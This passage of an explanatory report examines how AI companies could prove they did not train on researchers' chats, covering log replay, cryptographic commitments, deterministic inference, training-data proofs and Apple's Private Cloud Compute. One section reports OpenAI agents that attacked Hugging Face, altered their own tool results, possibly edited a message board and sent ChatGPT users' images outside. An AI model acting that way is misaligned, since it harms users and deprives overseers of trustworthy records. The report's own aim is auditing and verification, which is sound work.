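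A company can usually check the first two routes fairly easily. If it logs who opens a user's data, it can list every employee and program that opened a given account in a given week. OpenAI's confident denial for 8 September covers only these two routes. It is unsure about the other two, where access logs help little.

When OpenAI and Anthropic could not rule out that a model had a dangerous capability, they added safeguards. OpenAI also said "cannot rule out" about Buckmaster's data, but that led to no comparable precaution, and the mathematicians had no way to resolve the doubt.

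### What de-identification removes

De-identifying chats protects users if the training set leaks or an employee reads it, but it also prevents the company from checking whether it used someone's chats by looking up their account. A search for "Buckmaster" finds nothing whether or not his drafts are in the training set.

De-identified text still contains the ideas. Thom points out that removing the author's name from a new mathematical argument doesn't change the argument. A specialist might even recognise whose it is. De-identification can therefore stop a company from finding a researcher's contribution without stopping a model from learning it.

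Derived data is even harder to trace. Suppose a user spends a week trying to prove a lemma, a small step towards a larger theorem, and succeeds with a model's help. The company could turn the lemma into an exercise and reward a new model for proving it. The new model would practise a step the user thought worth proving without seeing any sentence the user wrote. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this with anyone's research, but its phrase "data derived from their usage" is broad enough to include it. Willison complains that he still doesn't know what companies mean when they say they use his data to improve their models, and OpenAI's denial is hard to interpret for the same reason.

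The odds also depend on how specific the question is. If a company trains on a random 1% of eligible conversations, any particular conversation has a 1% chance of being selected. But for a researcher with 500 eligible conversations, the chance that at least one was selected is 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%. A heavy user who left the setting on should expect that the company trained on something of theirs. It is much less likely that the company trained on the conversation with the crucial idea, or that doing so affected the result.

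### Why similar results prove little

All three disputes began because someone noticed a resemblance. A resemblance is strong evidence only if it would have been unlikely without the chats, and in these cases it could easily have arisen in other ways.

Published work is the most important other explanation for similar proofs, since two teams that start from the same papers may well end up with them. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the method of using an outside force to produce blow-up, and Scientific American describes it as the approach OpenAI's system used. Buckmaster also credits them with the ideas behind his own results. The non-sofic proof also builds on published work, including a 2019 paper that Thom co-authored. In Scientific American, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio says that OpenAI's researchers did their best to credit such ideas in their paper, though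 he criticises the company's publicity.

Thom replies that his approach was not the most promising one. Most specialists expected the answer to come from methods related to quantum games, so he wondered why Astra had chosen his route. This is some evidence, but there is a selection effect because OpenAI announces the attempts that succeed. If a system tries twenty approaches and only Thom's works, it will look to the public as if the system went straight to his. OpenAI could address this by disclosing what else Astra tried.

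Willison compares the Navier–Stokes case with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unknown flaw can now be enough for someone to find it with AI agents. Knowing that a problem has a solution makes it worth spending millions of dollars to find one, and OpenAI says the rumour of 1 September helped inspire its effort. By OpenAI's own account, then, the pair's work influenced the company, even if it used none of their data.

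Mestre points to a more specific resemblance in the enzyme work. Claude supported its finding with raw data from a 2022 experiment that recorded the RNA molecules in a microbe infected by jumbo phages. Mestre's team had analysed the same data a year earlier and told Claude about it. How suspicious the match is depends on how many suitable experiments were public. If there were ten equally good ones, the agents had a 10% chance of picking the same one at random. If there was only one, any competent search would have found it, and the match isn't evidence of training. Mestre accepts that it could be a coincidence, since researchers in his field do much the same things.

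The information may also have reached Claude from a source other than Mestre. The biotechnology company ReNegade Therapeutics filed for a patent in 2023 that covered his enzymes among others, and patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months. Such an application could list the enzymes without describing the whole system that Anthropic claims to have found. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, says many people in the field know about these systems, and some of them may have discussed the systems with Claude in chats that a search of only Mestre's account would miss.

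A difference between two results is not strong evidence either. A model could learn from a draft that an approach is promising and then find its own proof. Suppose, for illustration, that the two proofs would be similar 60% of the time if the company had trained on the drafts and 40% of the time if it had not. Someone who starts with a 10% suspicion should raise it to about 14% if the proofs are similar and lower it to about 7% if they differ. The suspicion would change little unless training on the drafts made similar proofs much more likely.

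Resemblance is strong evidence when it involves details nobody would reproduce by chance, such as the same mistake, an odd choice of notation or an arbitrary constant. A canary works on this principle. None of the three scientists has reported such a detail in the companies' results.

### Searching the training data

*A Modest Proposal*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, urges mathematicians to demand that OpenAI document which agents and training data it used, what prompts it gave and when. That would be a good start, but a general description of the training data would not show whether it contained a particular draft, so someone would have to search the data for it.

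The easiest search is n-gram matching, which OpenAI had offered to run on its chat logs. The company would look for runs of words or symbols that appear in both a researcher's drafts and the training data. Long formulas are useful because two people seldom write them identically. If the company had trained on the drafts with only the names removed, this search would probably find them. It would miss paraphrases and exercises based on a lemma from the drafts.

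To find those, the company can also search by meaning. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, then retrieves the passages whose lists are closest to the draft's. But these will often come from published papers on the same subject. For Buckmaster's drafts, the search would return the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. A specialist would have to focus on steps that appear in the drafts but nowhere in print, and might still be unable to tell who thought of them first.

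Either search must cover every stage of training, including exercises, ratings and text that older models wrote. Otherwise, a company could miss an idea that an older model learned from a chat and then wrote into the new model's training examples.

Test drafts can measure what share of drafts the search finds, as seeded conversations could for the chat logs, if the test drafts go through the same de-identification and processing as real chats. If the search finds 80% of them, an empty result should reduce a 10% suspicion to about 2%. If it finds only 20%, the suspicion should fall only to about 8%. An outsider should choose the test drafts, because OpenAI and Anthropic would both benefit from an empty result.

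### Keeping a list of accounts

A company could avoid most of this work by recording which accounts contributed to each training set before it removes the links between accounts and chats. It could replace each account number with a code that only a separate office can compute, and keep a table of codes, training sets and dates separately from the text. When a user asked, the office would compute the user's code and look it up. If the table was complete and the code was missing, the company could tell the user that their chats were not in any of the training sets.

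This would answer Thom's first question directly and make the two-month limit in OpenAI's second statement unnecessary. For chats that began after a training set closed, the dates alone would be enough. The table would also show when a user's opt-out took effect, which users can't currently check.

The table would reduce privacy, however. If someone can use a key to trace text back to a person, EU law treats the text as personal data, so a company has legal as well as ethical reasons to destroy the link. A company could make the table less revealing by recording only which accounts contributed to a training set, and not which passages came from each account. Even then, a thief who stole both the table and the key would learn whose chats the company had used. Companies that have already destroyed the links can't rebuild the table for old training sets, but they could start one for new sets.

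A list of accounts also can't be used to trace ideas that arrived through other people. If a colleague had pasted Mestre's manuscript into Claude, Mestre's own code would be missing from the table. Finding the manuscript would require a search by content.

### A model trained without the chats

Even if a company trained on a chat, the chat may have made no difference. To find out, someone would train two models the same way, one with the researcher's data and one without, then give both the same problem and the same computing power. If the model without the data succeeded just as often, the data did not help.

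For results on this scale, the experiment would be extremely expensive. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion of those tokens, which would cost roughly $6.5 million. One attempt by each model would prove little, because a model that succeeds half the time could easily fail once. If the data raised the chance of success from 50% to 80%, a standard calculation shows that each model would need about 36 attempts to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Together, the two models' attempts would cost about $470 million at public prices. OpenAI would pay less than that, but it would also have to train the second model.

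Some versions of this test would take less computing. OpenAI's Euler proof took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, so repeating it would be far easier than repeating the Navier–Stokes work. If the disputed chats entered only a late stage of training, the company could go back to a copy of the model saved before that stage and repeat the rest of the training without them.

A company may also already have a model trained before the chats took place. Buckmaster and Alpöge's breakthrough came on 15 August, so a model whose training data closed in July cannot have learned it from their chats. If that model could reach the Navier–Stokes proof by the same method, OpenAI would have shown that its system didn't need the August drafts. If it failed, the result would be hard to interpret, since the older model might be weaker. This test works best when the researcher shared the idea recently. Mestre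 had used Claude for three years, and a model from before then would be too weak for a fair comparison.

A comparison of this kind would show whether the data was necessary for the result, but not whether the company had used the data or whether using it was fair. A researcher might still object to a company training on an unpublished draft even if the model would have found the result without it.

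Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published any of these checks for the three disputes by December 2026. But OpenAI has begun giving outsiders access to the relevant kind of material. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. The assessors may see training data where their work requires it, according to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so the assessors are not looking for anyone's research drafts. Still, because OpenAI has accepted that outsiders can examine training data under controlled conditions, secrecy is now a weaker reason for refusing Thom or Buckmaster a similar check.

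## Replaying an AI system's run from its records

To confirm that nothing from Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts reached OpenAI's agents while they worked, an outsider would need a complete record of the run, including the web pages the agents read and their messages to one another, and a way to test whether that record was accurate. The prompts OpenAI offered to show would not be enough. In August 2026, outside reviewers tried to reconstruct another large OpenAI run from its records and described in detail what they could not check.

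### Reviews that only read the logs

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR published, relies on two records. One is a copy of a message board the agents had used, with about 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other is a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

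OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the attack, which can miss agents that left other signs. When the reviewers pointed out such gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some of these were also in the first set. To test the new set, the reviewers picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. Even if they had traced all 100, the result would support only the conclusion that the share was at least about 97%, at 95% confidence.

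Most of the transcripts were also missing short stretches, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset. The reviewers therefore thought they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If an agent did something only once, there was up to a 10% chance that the records didn't include it.

At least 96 transcripts also contained tool results that the agents had altered. An automated sweep found these, but it missed alterations that the reviewers already knew about, made by the agent that had started the message board. All the alterations the reviewers saw were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, the agents had permissions that probably allowed them to edit or delete messages on it. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board much, but could not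 rule it out.

Nobody could read so much text in six days, so the reviewers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of these AI readers missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The reviewers also had no access to the main model in the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, so they could not give it the same inputs again.

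The Indian Express criticises OpenAI for setting the dates the review covered. OpenAI has since been going through its agents' past activity month by month. According to Mint's *OpenAI is going month by month through rogue AI agent activity*, the company expects the work to take months and says most cases so far have been low severity. The cases include at least 53 in which an agent sent an image from a ChatGPT user to an outside service. Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei* reports that OpenAI had already removed the links between these images and their users' accounts. A search of OpenAI's own storage would not have found the outside copies, most of which OpenAI says it has deleted.

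Mediafax reports that Transluce, an independent research group, found further agent activity on government websites but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) describes another group, the Nightingale Collective, which found agent activity before and after the period covered by its first report. These outside traces are useful because OpenAI can't edit them. If most of the incidents that outsiders find also appear in OpenAI's review, the review is probably fairly complete. But this comparison works only if someone can tell which incidents involved OpenAI's agents.

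### Four levels of checking

A checker can do more with a record than read it. There are four levels of checks, and each can support a different absence claim.

| Level | What the checker does | What absence it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the log | Reads or searches the recorded actions | The log contains no action of a given kind |
| Replaying recorded tool results | Runs the software around the model again with the recorded answers and tool results, and repeats the tool calls that allow it | The recorded prompts contain no unexplained text, and the repeated tool results are genuine |
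| Re-running the model | Gives the same weights the recorded inputs and compares the outputs | No undeclared input shaped the answers |
| Re-running training | Repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the weights | No undeclared data shaped the weights |

Suppose an employee pastes a rival's unpublished draft into an agent's prompt and later deletes the draft from the log. Someone who only reads the log won't find it, but replaying the tool results may show that text is missing, because the software will build a shorter prompt than the one the model received. This works only if the company kept a separate record of the full prompt or its length, and the employee could have edited that record too.

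Re-running the model is much harder to defeat, because the original answers depended on the draft. If the draft affected one word in 20 of a 1,000-word answer, the re-run would differ from that answer in about 50 places, whereas a re-run from a true record should show almost no differences. The employee would also have to replace the answers and every later message that depended on them.

Replaying tool results is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and catches a different kind of falsehood. In one transcript that Wijk and colleagues examined, a command that should have printed "REAL" had the recorded result "SPOOFTEST". Running the command again would expose this, but re-running only the model would not, because the model did receive the false result. For a web page, the checker needs a saved copy, because the page may have changed.

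A successful re-run of the model cannot rule out two possibilities. The employee might have read the draft and put its main idea into a prompt in her own words. The re-run would still match because the prompt would be in the record, so only a person who knew the draft and read the prompts could notice. The company might also have trained the model on the draft. The re-run would match in that case too, because it uses the same weights as the original run. Only a check of the training can address that possibility.

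### What makes a record complete

To show that no undeclared input shaped an answer, the company has to record every channel through which information can reach the model. In a chat, these include the user's messages, the developer's hidden instructions, anything the system retrieved from earlier chats, and tool results. Agents that work together also receive one another's messages. If the record lacks a relevant input, the re-run will usually fail, but the failure won't show whether the omission was innocent. Transcripts with missing sections, like the ones METR received, would cause many such failures.

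The company also has to commit to the record's contents before anyone has a reason to change them. It can do this by publishing a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, called a commitment, while keeping the record itself secret. Changing one character of the record produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second record with the same fingerprint. One fingerprint can also cover millions of messages. The company fingerprints each message, combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint is left. It can then show that a message belongs to a set of 2.7 million by supplying only that message and 22 other fingerprints.

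A commitment shows that nobody has changed the record since the company published the fingerprint, but not that the record was accurate at that time. If OpenAI had published a fingerprint of the agents' message board every hour in July, METR could have checked the copy of 20 July against each one to see whether anyone had edited the older messages. A company that publishes its first fingerprint after a complaint has already had time to edit the record. Similarly, a company that hasn't committed to the weights could re-run a different model that it has since trained to give the recorded answers.

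The record must also include the random seeds. A seed is the starting number that determines all of a model's random choices between tokens. Without it, a checker can only tell that the recorded token was a plausible choice, not whether it was the one the model should have chosen. The company shouldn't be free to pick the seeds, because it could generate 1,000 answers with different seeds and record only the one it liked, and that answer would pass the check.

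Finally, someone outside the company should do the re-run. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. OpenAI's new arrangements with outside assessors could make a re-run possible. The terms that thezvi quotes can cover saved copies of models and source code as well as training data. OpenAI also provides for a secure environment on its premises, where outsiders could use confidential weights without taking them away.

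The first assessments are narrower than a replay. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months, and one claim it will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This is an absence claim about a very large set of records, so the result will depend on how complete they are. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software it is running, could provide part of the same assurance where no outsider can be present.

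### Why the same input can give different answers

Even with the right weights, inputs and seed, a re-run may not match the original. A language model does billions of additions for each token, and because computers store only a limited number of digits, the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

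In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines concluded that the main cause of this problem is the changing load on the server (He, 2025; quoted in Willison, 2025). A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Engineers had often blamed the problem instead on processors that run additions in parallel and combine them in whatever order they finish.

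Batch-invariant computation removes this cause by adding the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a post on the software company's blog, reports that in the Thinking Machines test, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs with ordinary software, but all 1,000 outputs matched with the batch-invariant version. Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. The method only helps if the original run used it too, because switching to it afterwards can't recover the order in which the server first added the numbers.

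Small differences matter because each token depends on the ones before it. If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text may then differ. Suppose this happens at one token in 10,000. A 1,000-token answer would match in full about 90% of the time, but a 48,000-token answer would match less than 1% of the time. A checker who has the model generate the whole answer again and requires an exact match would therefore reject many genuine records.

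### Checking without an exact match

The remedy is to feed the recorded text back into the model and compute which token it would have chosen at each position. A difference at one position then doesn't affect the comparison at later ones. This is also faster than generating the text again, because the model can process many recorded tokens at once. The extraction studies of books used the same kind of calculation.

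*DiFR* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. The company first declares exactly how it ran the model, including the weights, numerical precision, settings for random choice and seed. The verifier runs the model over each recorded input and output and scores how far the records diverge from that declaration. The verifier must then judge whether the divergence is only harmless numerical noise or the company did something different from what it declared, such as using another model.

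A strict threshold for the test will flag some honest answers, and a lenient one will miss some altered ones. The right balance depends on how many answers the verifier checks. If the test wrongly flags one honest answer in 1,000, someone who checks 3,000 answers should expect three false alarms. Three false alarms hardly matter if 30 of the answers were altered, but if only one was, most of the flagged answers would be honest. A second test of the flagged answers on the same type of hardware as the original run could remove many of the false alarms.

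*TOPLOC* (2025) instead proposes that the company store compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations while it is answering. These fingerprints stay similar when the calculations are similar, so a verifier can repeat the calculation and allow for small differences. An ordinary cryptographic fingerprint would not work because the smallest rounding difference would change it completely. In the researchers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

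That is a strong result for absence claims, since adding an undeclared draft to the prompt changes the prompt. But a check that raises no false alarms in n tests could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 3/n, and a rate too low to show up in a research paper can matter in a run with millions of messages. At one false alarm per 100,000 messages, checking 2.7 million messages would produce about 27. The perfect detection rate also applies only to the kinds of change the researchers tried, and a company that wanted to hide something could look for a change small enough to pass.

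TOPLOC's fingerprints take up only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, less than a thousandth of the space needed to store the internal calculations directly. But the company has to create the fingerprints during the run. The DiFR test instead uses the recorded inputs and outputs and the declared settings, so a company that kept all of these could still use it after a dispute begins.

### Proving what went into training

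To show that a model did not learn from someone's chats, a company would have to account for the model's weights in the same way as for its answers. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) use the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure a developer uses to convince a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights.

The most direct method is to repeat the training. The developer supplies the data in the order it was used, the settings and seeds, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier starts from one saved copy, trains on the supplied data, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. If it doesn't, the developer may have trained on other data or skipped some of the supplied data. Because large training runs are expensive, a verifier will normally repeat only some of the intervals.

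Choi and colleagues look for checks that need less computation and work with the usual ways of training large models. In one, the developer commits to a random seed in advance, so it can't later try many seeds to find one that makes a false account of the training look right. Another relies on temporary overfitting, where models do unusually well on examples they have just seen. If the developer lists a document as training data but a copy of the weights saved soon after its supposed use shows no such effect, the model probably didn't train on it. In the researchers' experiments, the checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all the known attacks from earlier work on proving that a developer had done the training it claimed.

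The overfitting check could also help in the disputes over researchers' chats, because the researchers can supply the text to look for. A verifier could test how well each saved copy of the model predicts Buckmaster's drafts and look for a sudden improvement. Such an improvement would be strong evidence of training on the drafts, especially if the model did not improve in the same way on similar unpublished drafts by other people. Finding no improvement would be weaker evidence that the company had not trained on them, because the effect fades and the verifier could miss it if the company saved copies too rarely. The effect might also be small if the company had trained only on a paraphrase or on an exercise made from the drafts.

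A single document is also hard to detect by repeating parts of the training. If a developer divides training into 1,000 intervals and the document entered in one of them, a verifier who repeats 50 at random has a 5% chance of choosing the right one. Repeating all 1,000 takes about as much computation as training the model again. Even then, one document among millions may change the weights by less than the rounding differences between two runs on the same data, in which case the verifier could detect it only if training were exactly reproducible.

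*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the protocol by Choi and colleagues does not work when the developer doesn't know all the data before training begins. This excludes reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily for their leading models, because the model produces much of the training data itself by attempting tasks. A company could commit to each batch of attempts just before training on it, which would at least stop it from changing the batch later. But the verifier would also have to re-run the model that made the attempts and the program that graded them.

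The same paper's list of unsolved problems includes proving that a developer did not use a given dataset. The developer has to show that its list of training data is complete, and someone then has to search that list for the disputed text. Proof-of-training-data addresses completeness, but the search can still miss a paraphrase, as a search of chat logs can.

### The Navier–Stokes run as an example

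OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run shows what a replay would involve. According to OpenAI, the agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 48,000 per message. Most of those tokens must have been reasoning, code and other text that the agents did not send to one another.

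To replay the run, OpenAI would need every message, the input each agent had when writing it, the seeds, the code the agents ran and the results. OpenAI moved the agents to a further trained version of the model during the work, so the record has to include both sets of weights and when each agent switched. The agents also read from a saved copy of the internet. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their result two days after the run ended, so the copy should not contain it. If OpenAI had committed to the copy, a checker could confirm that the result is absent and look for earlier leaks.

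The record should include the prompts from OpenAI's staff and the time each was sent. Scientific American quotes Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI sent a prompt only after information about the pair's work had reached the company. Timed commitments would show exactly what each prompt contained before and after that point. Codex also needs its own complete record, because its summaries of the groups' best ideas went into the agents' prompts. Re-running Codex would show whether those summaries came only from the agents' notes.

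If OpenAI had used TOPLOC throughout, the fingerprints for 130 billion tokens would have taken about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. By Morph's figure, batch-invariant software would have made the run about a third more expensive.

The checker doesn't have to re-run all 2.7 million messages. Suppose someone has altered a share f of the records, so that the recorded inputs no longer account for the messages. If the checker picks n messages at random and the test recognises every altered one, the chance of catching at least one is

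1 − (1−f)^n.

The table gives this chance for three sample sizes.

| Altered messages | Share of 2.7 million | 300 checked | 3,000 checked | 30,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27,000 | 1% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2,700 | 0.1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 270 | 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 27 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.00004% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Checking 3,000 messages would require processing about 144 million output tokens. At $50 per million tokens, the public price of GPT-6 Astra implied by Willison's estimate, this would cost about $7,200, plus the cost of processing everything each agent had read beforehand. OpenAI's internal model may cost more to run, but the check would still be cheap compared with the original work. If the test detects only half of the altered messages, the checker needs to sample about twice as many messages.

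The outside checker has to draw the sample after OpenAI has committed to the records. Otherwise, OpenAI could find out which messages were in the sample and make sure that those would pass the test. The checker can't draw a message deleted before the commitment, but the deletion may still show up, because the agents that read the message would have replied to something missing from their recorded inputs. If 100 later messages depended on it, all 100 should fail the test.

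Random sampling works well if the suspicion is that OpenAI fed the pair's work to large numbers of agents, but badly if one agent received one decisive hint. A sample of 30,000 messages would catch a single altered message only about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would require re-running 95% of the messages. The checker should therefore also work backwards from the proof, finding the message in which each important step first appeared, then the messages that its author had read, and so on back to the staff's prompts. If this chain contained 5,000 messages, the checker could re-run them all for about $12,000 at the same price. The checker has to build the chain from the records, because a list from OpenAI might omit the altered message.

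If every message in the chain and a large random sample of the rest passed, the result would strongly support OpenAI's statement that its agents did not see the pair's work during the run. It would not show why OpenAI's staff wrote the prompts they did, because a replay takes their decisions as inputs. Staff told different groups of agents to try different versions of the problem, later moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, and chose when to share ideas between groups. A staff member who had heard something about the pair's method could have favoured a promising group without mentioning the method in a prompt. OpenAI says its researchers saw none of the work, and a checker would have to test that through interviews and access logs.

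The replay also would not resolve OpenAI's admitted doubt about the pair's de-identified data, because any improvement from that data would be in the weights that both runs use. If the new model's training included reinforcement learning, the protocol by Choi and colleagues would not cover it. The drafts could also have entered training at an earlier stage, or through text that an older model wrote. The checker would then have to retrace the training of each contributing model, which is possible only if OpenAI kept the data, seeds and saved weights from all of those stages.

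## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: showing that prompts are not kept

Apple publishes the software for the servers that run part of its AI service, so that outsiders can check whether those servers are able to keep a prompt. A company that deletes every prompt can't supply the record of inputs that a replay requires. Searching the company's storage isn't enough either, because finding no prompts on the disks searched doesn't rule out copies elsewhere.

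### Deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep

Many AI customers have only a written promise that their data will be deleted. OpenAI promises to remove a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days, unless it has legal or security reasons to keep it. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in the newspapers' lawsuit, gave it a legal reason by ordering it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or privacy laws required it. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Wang wanted to know whether the deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of copying.

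According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. Customers using the zero-retention API were also unaffected, since OpenAI says it never stores their prompts or the answers and so had nothing to preserve.

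OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the parties reached in October. The company still had to keep what it had saved between April and September, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) adds that it had to keep data from accounts the *Times* had flagged. The saved data probably starts in April because chats that users deleted then were still within their 30-day retention period when Wang issued her order.

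A user who deleted a chat in June 2025 would have seen it disappear from their account as usual, but OpenAI had moved the content to a separate store. OpenAI announced this publicly, but users couldn't have discovered it from the product itself. Zero-retention customers had better protection, because a court can't order OpenAI to preserve logs it never writes. But they still had to take OpenAI's word that it wrote none.

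### One request from phone to server and back

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple introduced the system in *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), promising that "no user data is retained in any form after the response is returned". According to *PCC* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, this could be true of a system that only answers requests, but not of one that also trains models on them.

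The server has to read a prompt to answer it, so Apple can't protect prompts the way it protects iMessages, which its servers deliver without being able to read. Instead, Apple limits what the server can do with the prompt and has the phone check those limits before sending the prompt.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They found that requests to summarise text, such as an email, go to PCC, while proofreading stays on the device. The device decides this without telling the user, who has no setting to keep every request local.

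The phone first shows an Apple identity service that it is eligible, and receives a token. It then trades this token for a batch of one-time tokens, each of which is supposed to authorise a single request. Apple approves the one-time tokens with blind signatures, which let it sign them without seeing them. When a token comes back, Apple can tell that it is valid but not whose phone it came from.

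Next, the phone requests available servers, which Apple calls nodes. The load balancer, which distributes work among them, returns a small set. It receives no information that identifies the user, so nobody can use it to steer a particular person's prompts to a chosen machine. The request also travels through a relay run by another company, which sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. The relay hides that address from PCC, which can read the request. Dittmar and colleagues note that this separation works only as long as Apple and the relay's operator don't share addresses.

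Before sending the request, the phone compares the software fingerprints in each node's signed attestation with the releases listed in a public log. Apple can add releases to this log but can't remove one without detection. If the fingerprints match and the node has a valid certificate, the phone encrypts the request so that only the nodes it has checked can decrypt it. The load balancer and other equipment along the way don't have the keys.

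The node decrypts the request, runs the model and sends back the summary, and its software then deletes the data. Apple also recycles the node's working memory periodically, in case any data remains there by mistake. The node encrypts its data volume with a key that its security processor, the Secure Enclave, replaces at every restart and never stores, so nobody can read the old data after a restart. Between restarts, however, Apple's promise depends on the software deleting what it should, because no cryptographic method can force a machine to delete data it has read.

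Prompts could also leak through Apple's own staff. Engineers who run ordinary cloud services can usually log in to a server to fix a breakdown, and might copy users' data while doing so. Apple left remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging out of the nodes. Only measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance are supposed to leave a node.

Apple also plans for an attacker who has taken over a node. Suppose there were 1,000 nodes and each phone encrypted each request for ten random nodes. An attacker who controlled one node could decrypt at most about 1% of all requests. If one person made 300 requests, the attacker would still have up to a 95% chance of being able to decrypt at least one of them. The design therefore makes it hard to spy on a chosen person, but it doesn't guarantee that every prompt stays private if a node is compromised.

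### What outsiders can inspect

Apple claims that its published Private Cloud Compute software doesn't keep prompts and that its nodes run that software. Researchers can test the first claim because Apple publishes the program files for every production release, including the firmware that runs when a node starts. Apple also publishes source code for some security-critical components and provides a virtual environment for running the software on a Mac. Phones test the second claim through attestation. Users can also see on their devices which software releases handled their requests.

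Apple can wait up to 90 days after logging a release before it publishes the program files, so a phone may send prompts to software that no outsider has examined. If that software kept prompts, researchers might discover it only months later. Apple still couldn't give them a harmless version instead, because its fingerprint wouldn't match the one in the log.

Researchers can't confirm what the nodes run by reading the published source code alone. Dittmar and colleagues point out that PCC lacks reproducible builds, which would let anyone compile the source code and get exactly the program that Apple uses. Researchers have to study the compiled program instead, and Apple has stripped out the names that would help them understand it. They can still find a hidden log this way, but more slowly and with a greater chance of missing something.

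Users cannot check the server hardware from their phones. Apple photographs the components in high resolution before it seals each server, and checks the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. The server gets the certificate that phones look for only after these checks. Users have to trust that Apple does this properly, that the chip signing the attestation is sound, and that whoever guards the building is reliable. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access to a server might defeat some of its hardware protections and extract data while the server is processing it. It aims to make such attacks expensive to carry out on many servers and useless for targeting a particular user.

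### What independent researchers have found

Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that iPhones and Macs follow Apple's published protocol, with some deviations. For example, the researchers could use the same "one-time" token two to five times before PCC rejected it. PCC also accepted tokens from two different computers, although Apple's documentation described a check that should have prevented this. A value stored with each one-time token could also show which requests belonged together, though Apple gives only the node handling a request everything needed to link them.

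These weaknesses concern who may use PCC and how anonymous those users are. So does the attack in *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used tokens stolen from one device on another. None of them shows that Apple keeps prompts, but one finding matters for retention claims. Apple's published source code checks the signature on the phone's first token, but Dittmar and colleagues found that the live servers accepted tokens with the signature blanked out, so the check seems to be switched off. Someone who had read only the source code would have been wrong about what the servers do, and could be wrong in the same way about code that deletes prompts.

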